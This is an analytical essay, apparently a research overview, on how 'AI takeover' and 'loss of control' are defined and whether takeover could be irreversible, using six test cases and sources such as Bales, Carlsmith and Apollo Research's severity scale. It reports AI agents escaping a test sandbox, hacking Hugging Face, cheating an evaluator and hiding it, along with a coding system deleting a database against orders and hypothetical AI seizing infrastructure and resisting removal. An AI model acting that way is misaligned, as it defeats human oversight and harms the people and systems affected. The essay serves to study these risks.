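# AI takeover that humans cannot reverse: whether it is a meaningful category, and how it differs from alignment failure and misuse

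## The question and six test cases

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems actively seize power from humanity. Loss of control is a wider term for AI systems operating outside human control. The worry is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most capable AI must identify and report, and that a European Union code of practice lists it as a systemic risk. Experts disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are. Some find the severe scenarios implausible, and others think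 human extinction is possible.

Published definitions also disagree on whether AI systems taking power counts as a takeover if humans could still regain control.

The word "takeover" may or may not imply permanence. It could work like "coup", which still applies if the new regime collapses after three days, or like "extinction", which does not apply if the species survives. The choice matters in practice because people can repair a failure they can recover from, but can only prevent one they cannot. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that proving AI can do grave damage does not prove the damage would be permanent. Defining takeover as permanent therefore makes it harder to prove that AI could cause one, while leaving permanence out means accepting that some takeovers may be brief.

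### Basic terms

Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as an AI system that performs complex tasks and pursues goals with little or no human oversight. It can create files, act on the web or delegate work to other agents. Arguments about takeover mostly concern what the philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, calls goal-driven agents, which select actions because those actions promote some goal. Such agents need not be conscious or hostile. Money helps with a great many goals, so an agent with almost any goal might have a reason to acquire it, and the same reasoning applies to other kinds of power. The argument is conditional, and Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

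Bengio and colleagues define alignment as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. These humans may be the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole, so calling a system "aligned" is incomplete without specifying whose intentions count. For example, a system that does whatever a chief executive wants is aligned with the chief executive but may not be aligned with anyone else.

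Misalignment is the opposite propensity. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but that nobody had intended. Such a goal is harmless in a game-playing agent, but the fear is about far more capable systems whose goals are wrong in the same way.

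Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a narrower definition, in which a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. That definition largely excludes developers' misuse of their own systems, though they are among the people best placed to misuse them. *AI-enabled coups*, the summary of a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, lists leaders of advanced AI projects among the most likely plotters, along with heads of state and military officials. The broader definition is therefore better for questions about power.

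Aligning an AI system does not remove the danger of misuse and may increase it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI agents with general intelligence, poses catastrophic risks if it is misaligned. They argue that aligned AGI also creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, since an obedient system also obeys people with bad aims. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this trade-off, but that many current methods plausibly make misuse more dangerous.

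Control has two meanings in this literature, and writers often shift between them. The first is control of the AI, meaning the ability to influence how a system behaves, which includes adjusting or halting it. The second is people's control of their own affairs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines this second kind as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and gives four requirements. If a town wants clean tap water, for example, its council must be able to choose that goal and revise it. Someone must repeatedly measure the water, decide what to do and act. The waterworks need enough capacity to cope with droughts and burst pipes. The departments involved must not work against one another.

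So people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If a faulty AI system corrupts the town's water measurements, the council no longer controls its water supply, but the AI system doesn't control it either. Chin and colleagues also stress that control is relative to a party and a level: a household may have no say over its water while the city's engineers have plenty. Under such a broad definition, losses of control are common. Chin and colleagues accept this, writing that the potential for them has existed for a long time. Their account helps describe what people would lose in a takeover, but it does not by itself distinguish a takeover from more ordinary losses of control, such as a badly run waterworks.

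Bales, following earlier writing on takeover, roughly defines power as the type of thing that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money or control of general-purpose technology. Philosophers distinguish power over someone, which is the ability to get that person to do what he or she would not otherwise do, from power to do things, which is the capacity for a broad range of actions. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a book chapter on AI and power, illustrates power over someone with the example of Alice breaking Bob's arm. But such power need not leave anyone worse off. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for the players' good.

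Bales then distinguishes three ways humans could lose power to AI systems. Domination means the systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or otherwise build good daily lives. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops, which could happen even if people still eat well, marry and raise children.

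### Cause, holder of power, reversibility

Discussions of AI catastrophe tend to run three questions together. What caused the event? Who holds power afterwards? Can anyone undo it?

The cause may be an AI system with unintended goals, a person who wanted the outcome, or a malfunction. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which might occur even if researchers solved alignment. The cause may also be social pressure, as when competing firms adopt AI faster than they can supervise it and no single decision causes the damage.

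Shah and colleagues sort risks in roughly this way, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They chose these groups because a malicious person and a misaligned AI system call for different defences, but they acknowledge that the groups overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They describe loss of human control as a concrete area of risk that cuts across such groups. Yet they also place "unintended, active loss of control" under misalignment, so even this careful scheme includes an outcome among the causes.

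Power could afterwards be held by AI systems, a few people, humanity at large through its institutions, or no one. Several AI systems working at cross purposes, for example, could leave a society that nobody steers. The person who appears to be in charge may also not be the one who holds power. In the discussion beneath *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter imagines a leader who believes he is in command after a coup, while the AI systems keep him on only because he is useful in international politics. The commenter asks whether that is a human takeover or an AI takeover.

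Reversibility is also a separate question. Stix and colleagues place loss-of-control scenarios on two axes: severity, which covers how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how difficult the harm is to interrupt once it is under way. A brief event can kill many more people than a lasting one, which may kill nobody. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise treat the loss of recovery as a step that needs its own argument, since evidence for one step does not establish the next. In their illustrative chain, a dangerous process first has effects in the world, then spreads, then outruns efforts to stop it and becomes a catastrophe, and only after that does recovery fail.

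One example shows that the three questions are separate. A senior official orders an AI agent to lock every human operator out of the national electricity grid, and the agent does so. A human intention caused the lockout, and the agent did what the official wanted. Bengio and colleagues allow that a person might direct an AI system to undermine human control out of malice or a belief that humans should have less control over AI.

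The next morning, the official holds power over the grid if the agent keeps taking orders, and the agent holds it if not. But if the official dies in the night and the agent keeps carrying out the last instruction, which nobody else can change, it is hard to say that anyone holds power.

Whether engineers can regain control of the grid depends on other facts. They may be able to cut the network links and run the substations by hand within a day, or the agent may control everything they would need to do so. Engineers who find that they cannot regain control also learn nothing from that about who gave the order.

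A list of AI dangers that sets misuse, misalignment and takeover side by side therefore mixes causes with an outcome. It is a little like a list of health risks made up of smoking, infection and death before fifty. Every entry is worth worrying about, but misuse or misalignment can lead to takeover, just as smoking or infection can lead to an early death.

### The six cases

Each of the following cases fixes some of the facts about cause, power and reversibility. Some leave others open.

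1. The contained escape. During a security test, AI agents break out of the closed environment that their developer built for them, reach the internet and attack another company's computers. Defenders detect the agents and contain them within days.

2. The seizure. AI systems with goals that nobody intended take over power stations, data centres and communications networks. Governments and companies try to shut the systems down, cut them off and destroy their hardware, and every attempt fails.

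3. The coup. A small group controls AI systems that obey its members and no one else. With the help of those systems the group overthrows a government.

4. The lawful makers. A company's AI does exactly what its makers want. Through contracts, acquisitions and political influence, and without breaking any law, the makers gain lasting control over how society runs.

5. The handover. Voters and firms hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time because the systems decide faster or more cheaply. Nobody seizes anything, but in the end no one can run society without AI.

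6. The kind government. AI systems govern a society and treat its people well: the citizens are safe, prosperous and free in their private lives. No election, court or revolt can remove the systems from office.

The contained escape closely follows a real event. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models being tested on their ability to exploit vulnerable software had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Rogue AI Agent Escaped Its Test and Hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI Reveals* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the open internet and looked for information that would let them cheat on the test. Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and stopped the breach. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called this the first real instance of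 a loss-of-control scenario. It also reports that the immediate consequences were limited, but that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

The seizure has no real precedent. It is the standard picture of AI takeover, with the added assumption that the AI systems succeed. The coup is a short version of the scenario in *AI-enabled coups*. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse, but AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. A commenter in the same discussion raises the concern behind the lawful makers, writing that even without a coup he worries about everyone whom the controllers of a very powerful and obedient AI do not represent.

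*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence in small steps, is the nearest source for the handover. Its account of the state has a darker ending than the test case: AI systems provide most economic value and do most of the work of government, and citizens struggle to keep basic autonomy and dignity. The test case does not specify how well people live, because dependence on AI and mistreatment by it are separate problems.

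The kind government case comes from a dispute in political philosophy. Critics of benevolent AI rule compare its subjects to well-treated pets, which live comfortably but are not free because their owners could interfere with them at will. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) examines whether domination by a friendly and vastly superior AI would be so bad, and its subtitle suggests it might not be. The test case stipulates good treatment to rule out cruelty as an objection, so anyone who still objects must object to the arrangement itself.

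## How AI takeover and loss of control are defined

Adam Bales has written the fullest analysis of AI takeover, which is about who holds power. Expert panels and lawmakers wrote the best-known definitions of loss of control, which is about whether people can direct or stop an AI system. The two sets of definitions serve different purposes and do not correspond exactly.

### Takeover and disempowerment

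For Bales, an AI takeover happens when AI systems seize power and humanity loses power as a result. He complains that writers mostly argue that AI systems might soon acquire vast power, and say much less about why humans would then lose theirs. He grants for the sake of argument that AI systems seize power, and asks what would follow.

He sets aside two other routes to disempowerment in which no AI system seizes power. A group of people might use AI to seize power over everyone else, or AI might make the world so complex that people struggle to understand and shape it. Setting these routes aside rules out the coup and probably the handover among the six test cases.

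Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination concerns power over people, incapacitation concerns power to do things, and disenfranchisement is a loss of influence by humanity as a species. Bales counts even a single human dictator's whims as human influence, so humanity is not disenfranchised by a successful coup, though nearly everyone may lose influence. Disenfranchisement is therefore a poor measure of how free a society is, but it is useful for distinguishing AI rule from human tyranny.

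Power can amount to domination even if nobody uses it, as in Philip Pettit's account of freedom. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people should want to avoid AI having such power too, even if it goes unused. Bales thinks this kind of domination would follow fairly easily once capable AI systems ran armies and economies, since they could coerce people at any time. The citizens in the kind government case live under this sort of power. They live well, so they are not incapacitated, but they have no say in where their society is going. Bales concentrates on active domination, where AI systems use their power over people, because he thinks the case for expecting it needs more work.

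### From AI power to human disempowerment

It is tempting to think of power as a chair that only one party can sit in. If AI systems gain power, humans must lose it. Bales spells the argument out and shows that it fails:

1. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses power.
2. AI systems will gain power to do things.
3. Therefore humans will lose power.

The argument is invalid because "power" means something different in each premise. One person can gain power to do things without taking it from anyone else. If a researcher finds a cure for cancer and grows rich, she can do much more than before, and so can the patients who recover.

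The second premise is about power to do things. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that it helps with almost any goal, and that reason has nothing to do with ruling anyone. Reaching the conclusion requires explaining how highly capable AI systems would come to take something away from people, and Bales finds two ways to do so.

One reason an AI system might want power over people is that it could help the system achieve its other goals. Human labour is useful, and people left to themselves might switch the system off or build a rival. Whether this would be domination depends on what makes such power illegitimate. Bales takes two views from the philosopher Amy Allen's work. On the first, power over people is domination unless its holder uses it for their benefit, so an AI system pursuing its own ends would be dominating them. On the second, power is not domination if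 people do benefit, even if its holder has other aims, so a system that hired people at good wages might not be dominating them. Bales prefers the first, stricter view.

An AI system could also gain power over people without taking any interest in them. Land, minerals and factories are limited, so a system that acquires them may leave less for others. It might also use them to change the world in ways that are bad for humans. Someone who poisons a forest similarly limits what later generations can do there without giving them orders.

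How much people would lose depends largely on whether AI systems have what Bales, following earlier work, calls broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. A stock-trading system might have the goal of advising, within the next minute, on one particular trade. That goal requires few resources and doesn't depend on who governs. Another system might have the goal of making as much money as possible, by any means and over any period. It could use every resource it can get, and even slight human interference hinders it. Widespread incapacitation or disenfranchisement becomes plausible if AI systems have goals of the second kind, and Bales regards it as an open empirical question whether they will. He allows that systems with modest goals could also cause such losses. Many of them could together strip people of what they need, or, if seizing civilisation were easy enough,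 a coalition of them might agree to do it and share the proceeds.

Ruling humans would be useful to an AI system only if its capability fell in a middle range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker system could not rule, and a much stronger one might have no reason to, since it could do the work better itself and humans would pose little threat to it. If AI improves gradually, some systems should pass through this zone. But perhaps no such zone exists, because any system able to overpower humanity would already have no need to rule it.

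Even inside the zone, an AI system would have reason to use force only if force worked better than trade. Conquest is risky because people might fight back with the AI systems they still controlled, or ally with some AI systems against others. A system that wanted human labour might do better to pay for it. Trade can also leave one side powerless against the other, but anyone who predicts takeover by that route also has to explain how it would happen.

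An AI system seeking resources might have a use for the land people live on, even if it did not depend on people and they posed no threat to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, extended this point to human bodies, which are made of atoms an AI could use for something else. Bales replies that nobody has established that AI systems will have such insatiable goals, and that the claim relies on other disputable assumptions.

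Bales also raises the possibility, in a footnote, that disempowerment might be temporary. A system of middling capability could subdue humanity while people were still useful or threatening to it, then leave them alone once it grew so capable that it had no more reason to subdue them. This is most plausible if its goals are narrow. The scenario is speculative, and a system with broader goals might keep everything it had taken. But it matters for reversibility because Bales's definition doesn't require disempowerment to last. This would still count as a takeover, even though it ended and people regained power without doing anything to recover it.

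Disempowerment also doesn't have to be dreadful. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. They might leave Earth alone out of slight concern for humans, or because humans had weapons that would make an attack too damaging to them. People would still run everything they run today, but they would have no say in most of what happened in the galaxy. Bales calls this disenfranchisement but hesitates to call it disempowerment, because he thinks the choice of word depends partly on how bad the situation is. Even a permanent takeover could therefore take from people almost everything they now have or almost nothing, so calling a takeover irreversible is not very informative without saying which power people have lost.

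Those most worried about takeover, such as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, imagine AI systems that are far more capable than humans and pursue broadly scoped goals without limit. Bales thinks the case for disempowerment is relatively strong if those assumptions hold, but he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

### Can AI take over lawfully?

"Seize" suggests force or fraud, but Bales also considers AI systems that gain power over people by getting rich and employing them, so it is unclear how broadly he would apply the word. Joe Carlsmith, whose definition of power Bales adopts, addressed the question directly when a reader raised a case in an online discussion.

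The reader imagined a society that grants AIs legal rights and accepts them as members. Humans survive and do well, but over time the AIs lawfully accumulate most of the wealth, political power and social status. The AIs are sentient and very competent, and most have strange goals. They may hold office and write laws. Many humans upload their minds onto computers and stop calling themselves human. The reader asked whether this was an AI takeover, whether it was a bad one, and whether the humans were disempowered.

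Carlsmith defines an AI takeover as any scenario in which AIs that do not descend directly from human minds end up with most of the power or resources. The AIs need not have seized power, and the result may even be pretty good for people. Uploaded humans do not count as AIs under this definition, so whether a scenario that includes them is a takeover depends on how much power they hold. If AIs hold most of the power instead, Carlsmith would call the scenario a takeover and say that humans had been disempowered.

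Carlsmith treats whether the takeover was bad as a separate question. He counts a takeover as bad if the AIs strongly violate human norms of cooperation, for instance by violence or breaking the law, or if the future turns out to have very little value, or both. The reader's AIs behave cooperatively, so whether their takeover is bad depends on what they then do with their strange goals. Carlsmith admitted that the exchange made him more inclined to focus on uncooperative takeovers, which would spare him that judgement about value.

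Carlsmith's definition therefore depends on who ends up with power, while Bales's depends on how they got it. The kind government is a takeover for Carlsmith however the AI systems came to office, but for Bales it depends on whether they seized power or were elected. The handover might also count for Carlsmith, if AI systems rather than their owners end up with most of the power. His phrase "end up with" suggests a fairly settled outcome, but he does not say how long it must last.

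The narrower use of "takeover" is useful in practice because stopping an AI system from breaking into a power station is a different job from deciding what an AI system may own. But legality cannot be the only test, since obeying the law proves little once AI systems can write it. A better test may be whether the AI systems acted to get power that people would have withheld if they had understood what was happening and been able to refuse. By that test, AI systems that bought up an economy over decades, in open sales that anyone could have blocked, did not seize it, but they would have if they had got the same assets by lying to the sellers.

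### Official definitions of loss of control

In other industries, "loss of control" rarely means a permanent loss. Stix and colleagues found that regulators in aviation can use the term for an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and those in the nuclear industry for a runaway chain reaction or a misplaced radioactive source. In the car industry, they found, it can mean a turning motion that takes the car off the driver's course. A driver who skids can regain control within seconds.

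Some of the best-known definitions of AI loss of control are much stricter. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines it as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues point out that this does not settle whether a scenario counts if people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost.

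In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues close this gap by including scenarios in which "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible", so the definition now covers cases where recovery is possible but very costly. The earlier test, whether there is a clear path to regaining control, depends partly on what people know at the time, and they might overlook a path that exists. The new test depends on whether recovery is in fact extremely costly or impossible, although people may have to guess at that too. Both versions leave open what exactly makes control impossible to regain.

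Neither edition makes harm part of the definition. Bengio and colleagues write that the scenarios vary in severity, but they concentrate on the severe ones. They distinguish all the scenarios from unwanted behavior in present-day systems. They also limit themselves to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. In passive loss of control, as in the handover, people lose control by relying too heavily on AI, without the AI undermining their oversight.

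The *Singapore Consensus*, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety, used nearly the same words in 2025 to describe advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control, with "no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) treat AI behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of loss of control. On this usage, a model that cheats its testers has not yet caused a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues say behaviour that undermines control is already a major problem for safety testing, because some models can tell when they are being tested. They want researchers to define clear red lines for such abilities and tendencies.

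The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses a looser definition. It covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and has no condition about whether they can regain that ability. Stix and colleagues apply this definition to two real incidents. In one, an AI coding system wiped a company's live database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. In the other, OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Read literally, the Code would treat both as losses of control, because nobody reliably directed either system.

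Stix and colleagues argue that its drafters cannot have meant this, because systemic risks under the Code must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. An unwanted purchase meets neither condition. That seems right about the Code as a whole, but the restriction comes from the surrounding text, so it no longer applies when someone uses the definition elsewhere.

The word "or" in the definition is also ambiguous, because it could mean that control is lost when people lose any one of the three abilities or only when they lose all three. A disobedient system that its user can easily switch off is out of control on the first reading but not on the second. Stix and colleagues use the first reading when they test the definition on everyday mishaps. The second would exclude many of those mishaps without any appeal to systemic risk.

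A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the United States Congress in 2025 goes further. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. The bill's definition covers an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, changes its safety constraints without permission, works outside its intended scope, pursues goals other than the intended ones, or subverts oversight and shutdown. It also covers any other unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity. On the natural reading, only this last item requires harm, so a coding assistant that edits a file it was told to leave alone would meet the definition. Such a broad definition may be sensible for a department asked to look for early signs of trouble, but it would be hard to call everything it covers a catastrophe.

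California's Senate Bill 53 classifies loss of control as a critical safety incident, which developers must report and respond to. These duties make little sense if the law covers only events that nobody can undo, because they require developers who can still respond and an authority that can still receive the report. But the word "critical" suggests something more serious than a mistaken purchase.

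The newest definition comes from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts convened by the General Assembly. The panel counts control as lost when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. This definition appears in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the press release for the panel's September 2026 brief on the attack on Hugging Face, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief describes how the agents escaped, communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

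The wording resembles the EU Code's, has the same problem with "or", and does not mention recovery. The panel separately refers to "severe" loss of control, so it evidently allows for milder kinds. It does not predict severe loss of control, but it warns against treating that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system that summer. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and sits on the Singapore steering committee, so the differences between these documents are not simply disagreements between separate groups of people.

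The table compares the definitions on the points that matter most for reversibility.

| Definition | Must control be irrecoverable? | Must the harm be severe? | Are everyday faults covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Close to it: no clear path back | No | No |
| Bengio and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Yes, or recoverable only at extreme cost | No | No |
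| *Singapore Consensus*, 2025 | Close to it: no clear path back | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Only because the Code deals with systemic risks | Yes, if read literally and out of context |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | No, since developers must respond and report | "Critical" suggests so | Probably not |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Only for the last item on the list | Yes |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026 | No | No | Some, if losing one ability is enough |

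Whether the contained escape counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Its agents escaped their developer's direction for a time, which is enough under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and arguably under the UN panel's wording. But defenders stopped them within days with bearable losses, so under the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* no loss of control took place. Two people may therefore disagree about whether AI has already escaped human control while agreeing about every fact.

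### Apollo Research's scale

Stix and colleagues respond to this disorder by sorting events into three grades instead of looking for a single cut-off. The lowest is deviation, which they do not count as loss of control. It covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

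In one of the bounded scenarios, for example, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. The AI resists removal, but people eventually take the affected systems offline. Recovery was therefore possible, even though there was no clear way to achieve it at the time.

To build the scale, the team reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could bring about a particular outcome, and kept those that fitted at least one of the four official definitions in the EU Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 safety report and the 2025 *Singapore Consensus*. Only 12 of the 40 remaining scenarios described the outcome concretely enough for the team to estimate the cost of the damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, two involved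 engineered pandemics, and two involved disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four were a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

The team then scored each scenario by its economic cost. For about half of them they found an existing estimate for a similar disaster, and for the rest they made rough calculations of their own. The scale runs from 0 for a loss of one dollar to 100 for a loss of $550 trillion:

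score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The scale is logarithmic, so a tenfold increase in cost adds just under seven points. The least expensive of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71. An accident costing $1 million would score 41, so the scores may make events seem more alarming than they are.

Stix and colleagues base the line between deviation and bounded loss of control on a threshold from American emergency planning. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set $1 billion in losses as the point at which a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event. Adjusted for inflation, this is about $1.4 billion, or 62 on Stix and colleagues' scale. They put the upper line at existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They found no numerical threshold for that in the literature, so its position on the graph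 is only illustrative. Eight scenarios fell between the two lines, the four extinction scenarios were at the top, and none counted as a deviation.

The team concludes that writers mostly use "loss of control" for very destructive events, unlike anything AI has yet caused. This is a fair description of the 12 scenarios, but the sample cannot show that smaller failures fall outside the concept. People who write detailed disaster scenarios tend to choose large disasters, and the team could only use scenarios whose damage they could price. They acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is comparatively easy to calculate.

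A more serious limitation is that the graph uses the same cost estimate for both its axes, severity and persistence, so every scenario has the same score on each. Stix and colleagues did this because the works they read rarely gave enough detail to estimate persistence separately. They think severity and persistence track each other closely enough in these 12 cases, and longer blackouts and recessions do generally cost more. But the graph cannot show a brief event that kills millions, or a permanent one that kills nobody.

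The kind government is an example of this gap. Nobody can ever remove its AI rulers, so it should count as about as persistent as a case can be. Yet its citizens are prosperous and may have lost nothing in money terms. Scored by cost, the most permanent of the six cases would sit near the bottom of the graph. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their study as too uncertain, along with any scenario in which loss of control turns out well. Their strict category therefore includes human extinction but not survival under permanent AI rule.

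Persistence is also not quite the same as being unable to regain control. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, which leaves the fallen ones down. They measure persistence by both how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and how hard it is to stop the process it has started. Suppose an AI system releases a dangerous virus and engineers delete the system an hour later. The AI is gone, but the event is highly persistent because the epidemic carries on for years. The reverse is also possible, since people might stop an AI system from doing further harm and still never get back the offices and resources it took.

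The scale is still useful for sorting disasters by size, as emergency planners need to do. It also helps classify the contained escape, whose limited immediate damage suggests a deviation. Stix and colleagues admit a difficulty that no graph of outcomes can remove: control may be lost gradually, and nobody may be able to say when it was lost, especially in advance.

### Control as getting what one aims for

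All these definitions describe a loss of control, but Chin and colleagues complain that even people who discuss it at length seldom say what control is. Their own account starts from what people want. They give the example of a farmer who has an excellent harvest but cannot cook and so still goes hungry, to illustrate that control over crops is only a means to eating.

They define control as setting plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieving them, provided the goals are not a foregone conclusion. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. "Plausibly attainable" rules out goals such as faster-than-light travel. "Reliably" rules out winning the lottery without cheating, which depends on luck. The last condition rules out goals such as having the sun rise, which it does whatever people do.

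Chin and colleagues also distinguish an entity, which sets a goal, from a system, which is the means of achieving it. An entity can be one person, a company or even a loose research community. AI will often be part of the system, but they think a more autonomous AI agent can also be an entity.

Like the town with the corrupted water measurements, a court could lose control without any AI gaining it. If people flood the court with evidence they have fabricated using AI, it may no longer be able to reliably establish what happened in the cases before it. It would then have lost some of its control, even though the AI may have done exactly what its users asked. A definition that covers only disobedient AI would exclude this case.

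Chin and colleagues think people can control what matters to them without controlling AI systems. If an AI system escaped onto an abandoned satellite, where nobody could remove it and it could affect nothing, the strict official definitions would count this as a loss of control over an AI. But people on the ground would still set and achieve the same goals as before.

Chin and colleagues discuss an objection from Watson and Brezovec, who argue that control over societies was never possible because political systems follow their own internal logic, so outsiders can disturb them but never command them. Chin and colleagues reply that the disagreement is partly about framing. Someone who understands how a system responds and can reliably intervene to produce the desired result has imperfect but meaningful control. Without this notion of control, it would be hard to describe the difference between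 a government that can still steer its economy and one that cannot.

Chin and colleagues deliberately leave "plausibly" and "reliably" to context, so the definition does not specify how many failures amount to a loss of control. But it does show why it matters whether an AI system is out of control, which the official definitions mostly assume. It also complements Bales's account. The citizens of the kind government can achieve most of their private goals, so they keep control over their private lives and, with it, what Bales would call the power to build a good life. But they cannot set the goal of being governed by someone else and achieve it, so they lose their influence over where society goes.

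### Where the two terms come apart

The seizure counts as a takeover under both Bales's and Carlsmith's definitions, and as a loss of control under every definition in the table. Writers often have this case in mind, so the two terms can sound like synonyms.

An AI takeover nearly always involves a loss of control in the loose sense. If people could still direct or stop the AI systems whenever they chose, the systems would hold power only with their permission, and humanity would not have lost much. In the coup, the AI systems follow the plotters' orders and never leave their makers' control, so the takeover is a human one, even though most citizens lose power.

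Under strict definitions of loss of control, an AI takeover does not always count as one. If AI systems seized a country's government and the population regained control two weeks later by cutting the power to two data centres, this would appear to be a takeover of that country on Bales's approach. At a larger scale, it would be a takeover of humanity. But it would not be a loss of control under the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, because people regained control easily. Bales's example of temporary AI rulers is harder to classify, because their rule ends when they lose interest in humans as they grow more capable, even though people could never have forced them out.

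Loss of control can also happen without a takeover, even when it is permanent. For example, a program might copy itself across millions of machines and hide so well that nobody could remove it without scrapping half the world's computers. Regaining control would be extremely costly, so the strict definition would apply. But if the program only used a little spare processing time, people would still run their own affairs, and it would not have taken over.

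Reversing a takeover may also differ from regaining control of an AI system. Engineers could switch off every AI minister in the kind government and find that no human still knew how to run the tax system or the hospitals. They would have regained control of the AI, but it is less clear whether the citizens would have regained their power.

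## What "no route to regain control" means, and whether anything could meet the description

Anyone who says there is "no route to regain control" has to specify control of what, because engineers might switch off every AI minister without returning power to the citizens. The phrase also leaves out which humans would regain control, how long they have, and how much they could bear to lose in the attempt. People who disagree about whether an AI takeover could be irreversible may only be assuming different answers to these questions.

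### Four settings

Suppose AI systems seize the government, port and power stations of a small island country. The islanders have no weapons that could dislodge the systems. But most of the island's electricity comes through an undersea cable that a neighbouring country could cut.

Whether a loss of control is irrecoverable depends on which humans we mean. The islanders can regain control only with their neighbours' help. Writers on AI takeover usually mean humanity as a whole, which makes a loss harder to call irrecoverable, since someone may have the means to reverse it. The word "humans" is even harder to apply when a few people rule the rest.

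Whether people can regain control depends on what they need to control. Cutting the cable would stop the AI systems, but the islanders would regain control of their country only if they could then form a working government. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a more important one. If the AI systems had taken only the port, for example, the islanders would still be running the island.

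Whether a loss of control counts as irreversible depends partly on how much time is allowed for reversing it. A ninety-year occupation is temporary for a country, but permanent for most of the adults who were there when it began, because they die before it ends. A loss may also be easy to reverse in the first week and very hard a year later.

How acceptable the harm is depends partly on who suffers it. If the neighbours cut the cable in January, the island's hospitals lose their heating and thousands of patients may die. The neighbours might accept those deaths more readily than the islanders would.

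These four settings let us define the phrase exactly. A loss of control is irrecoverable if the chance that the stated humans regain the stated kind of control, within the stated time and at no more than the stated cost, is close to zero. The threshold is a matter of choice, and the examples below use 1%. The seizure of the island is irrecoverable for the islanders alone but recoverable for the islanders and their neighbours together. These claims are consistent because they concern different groups of humans.

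### Four reasons people might not regain control

Humans have no route to regain control if nothing they could do would restore it. Extinction is the clearest case, because nobody is left to act. Survivors could also have no route if AI systems controlled all the energy, machines and communications needed for an attempt.

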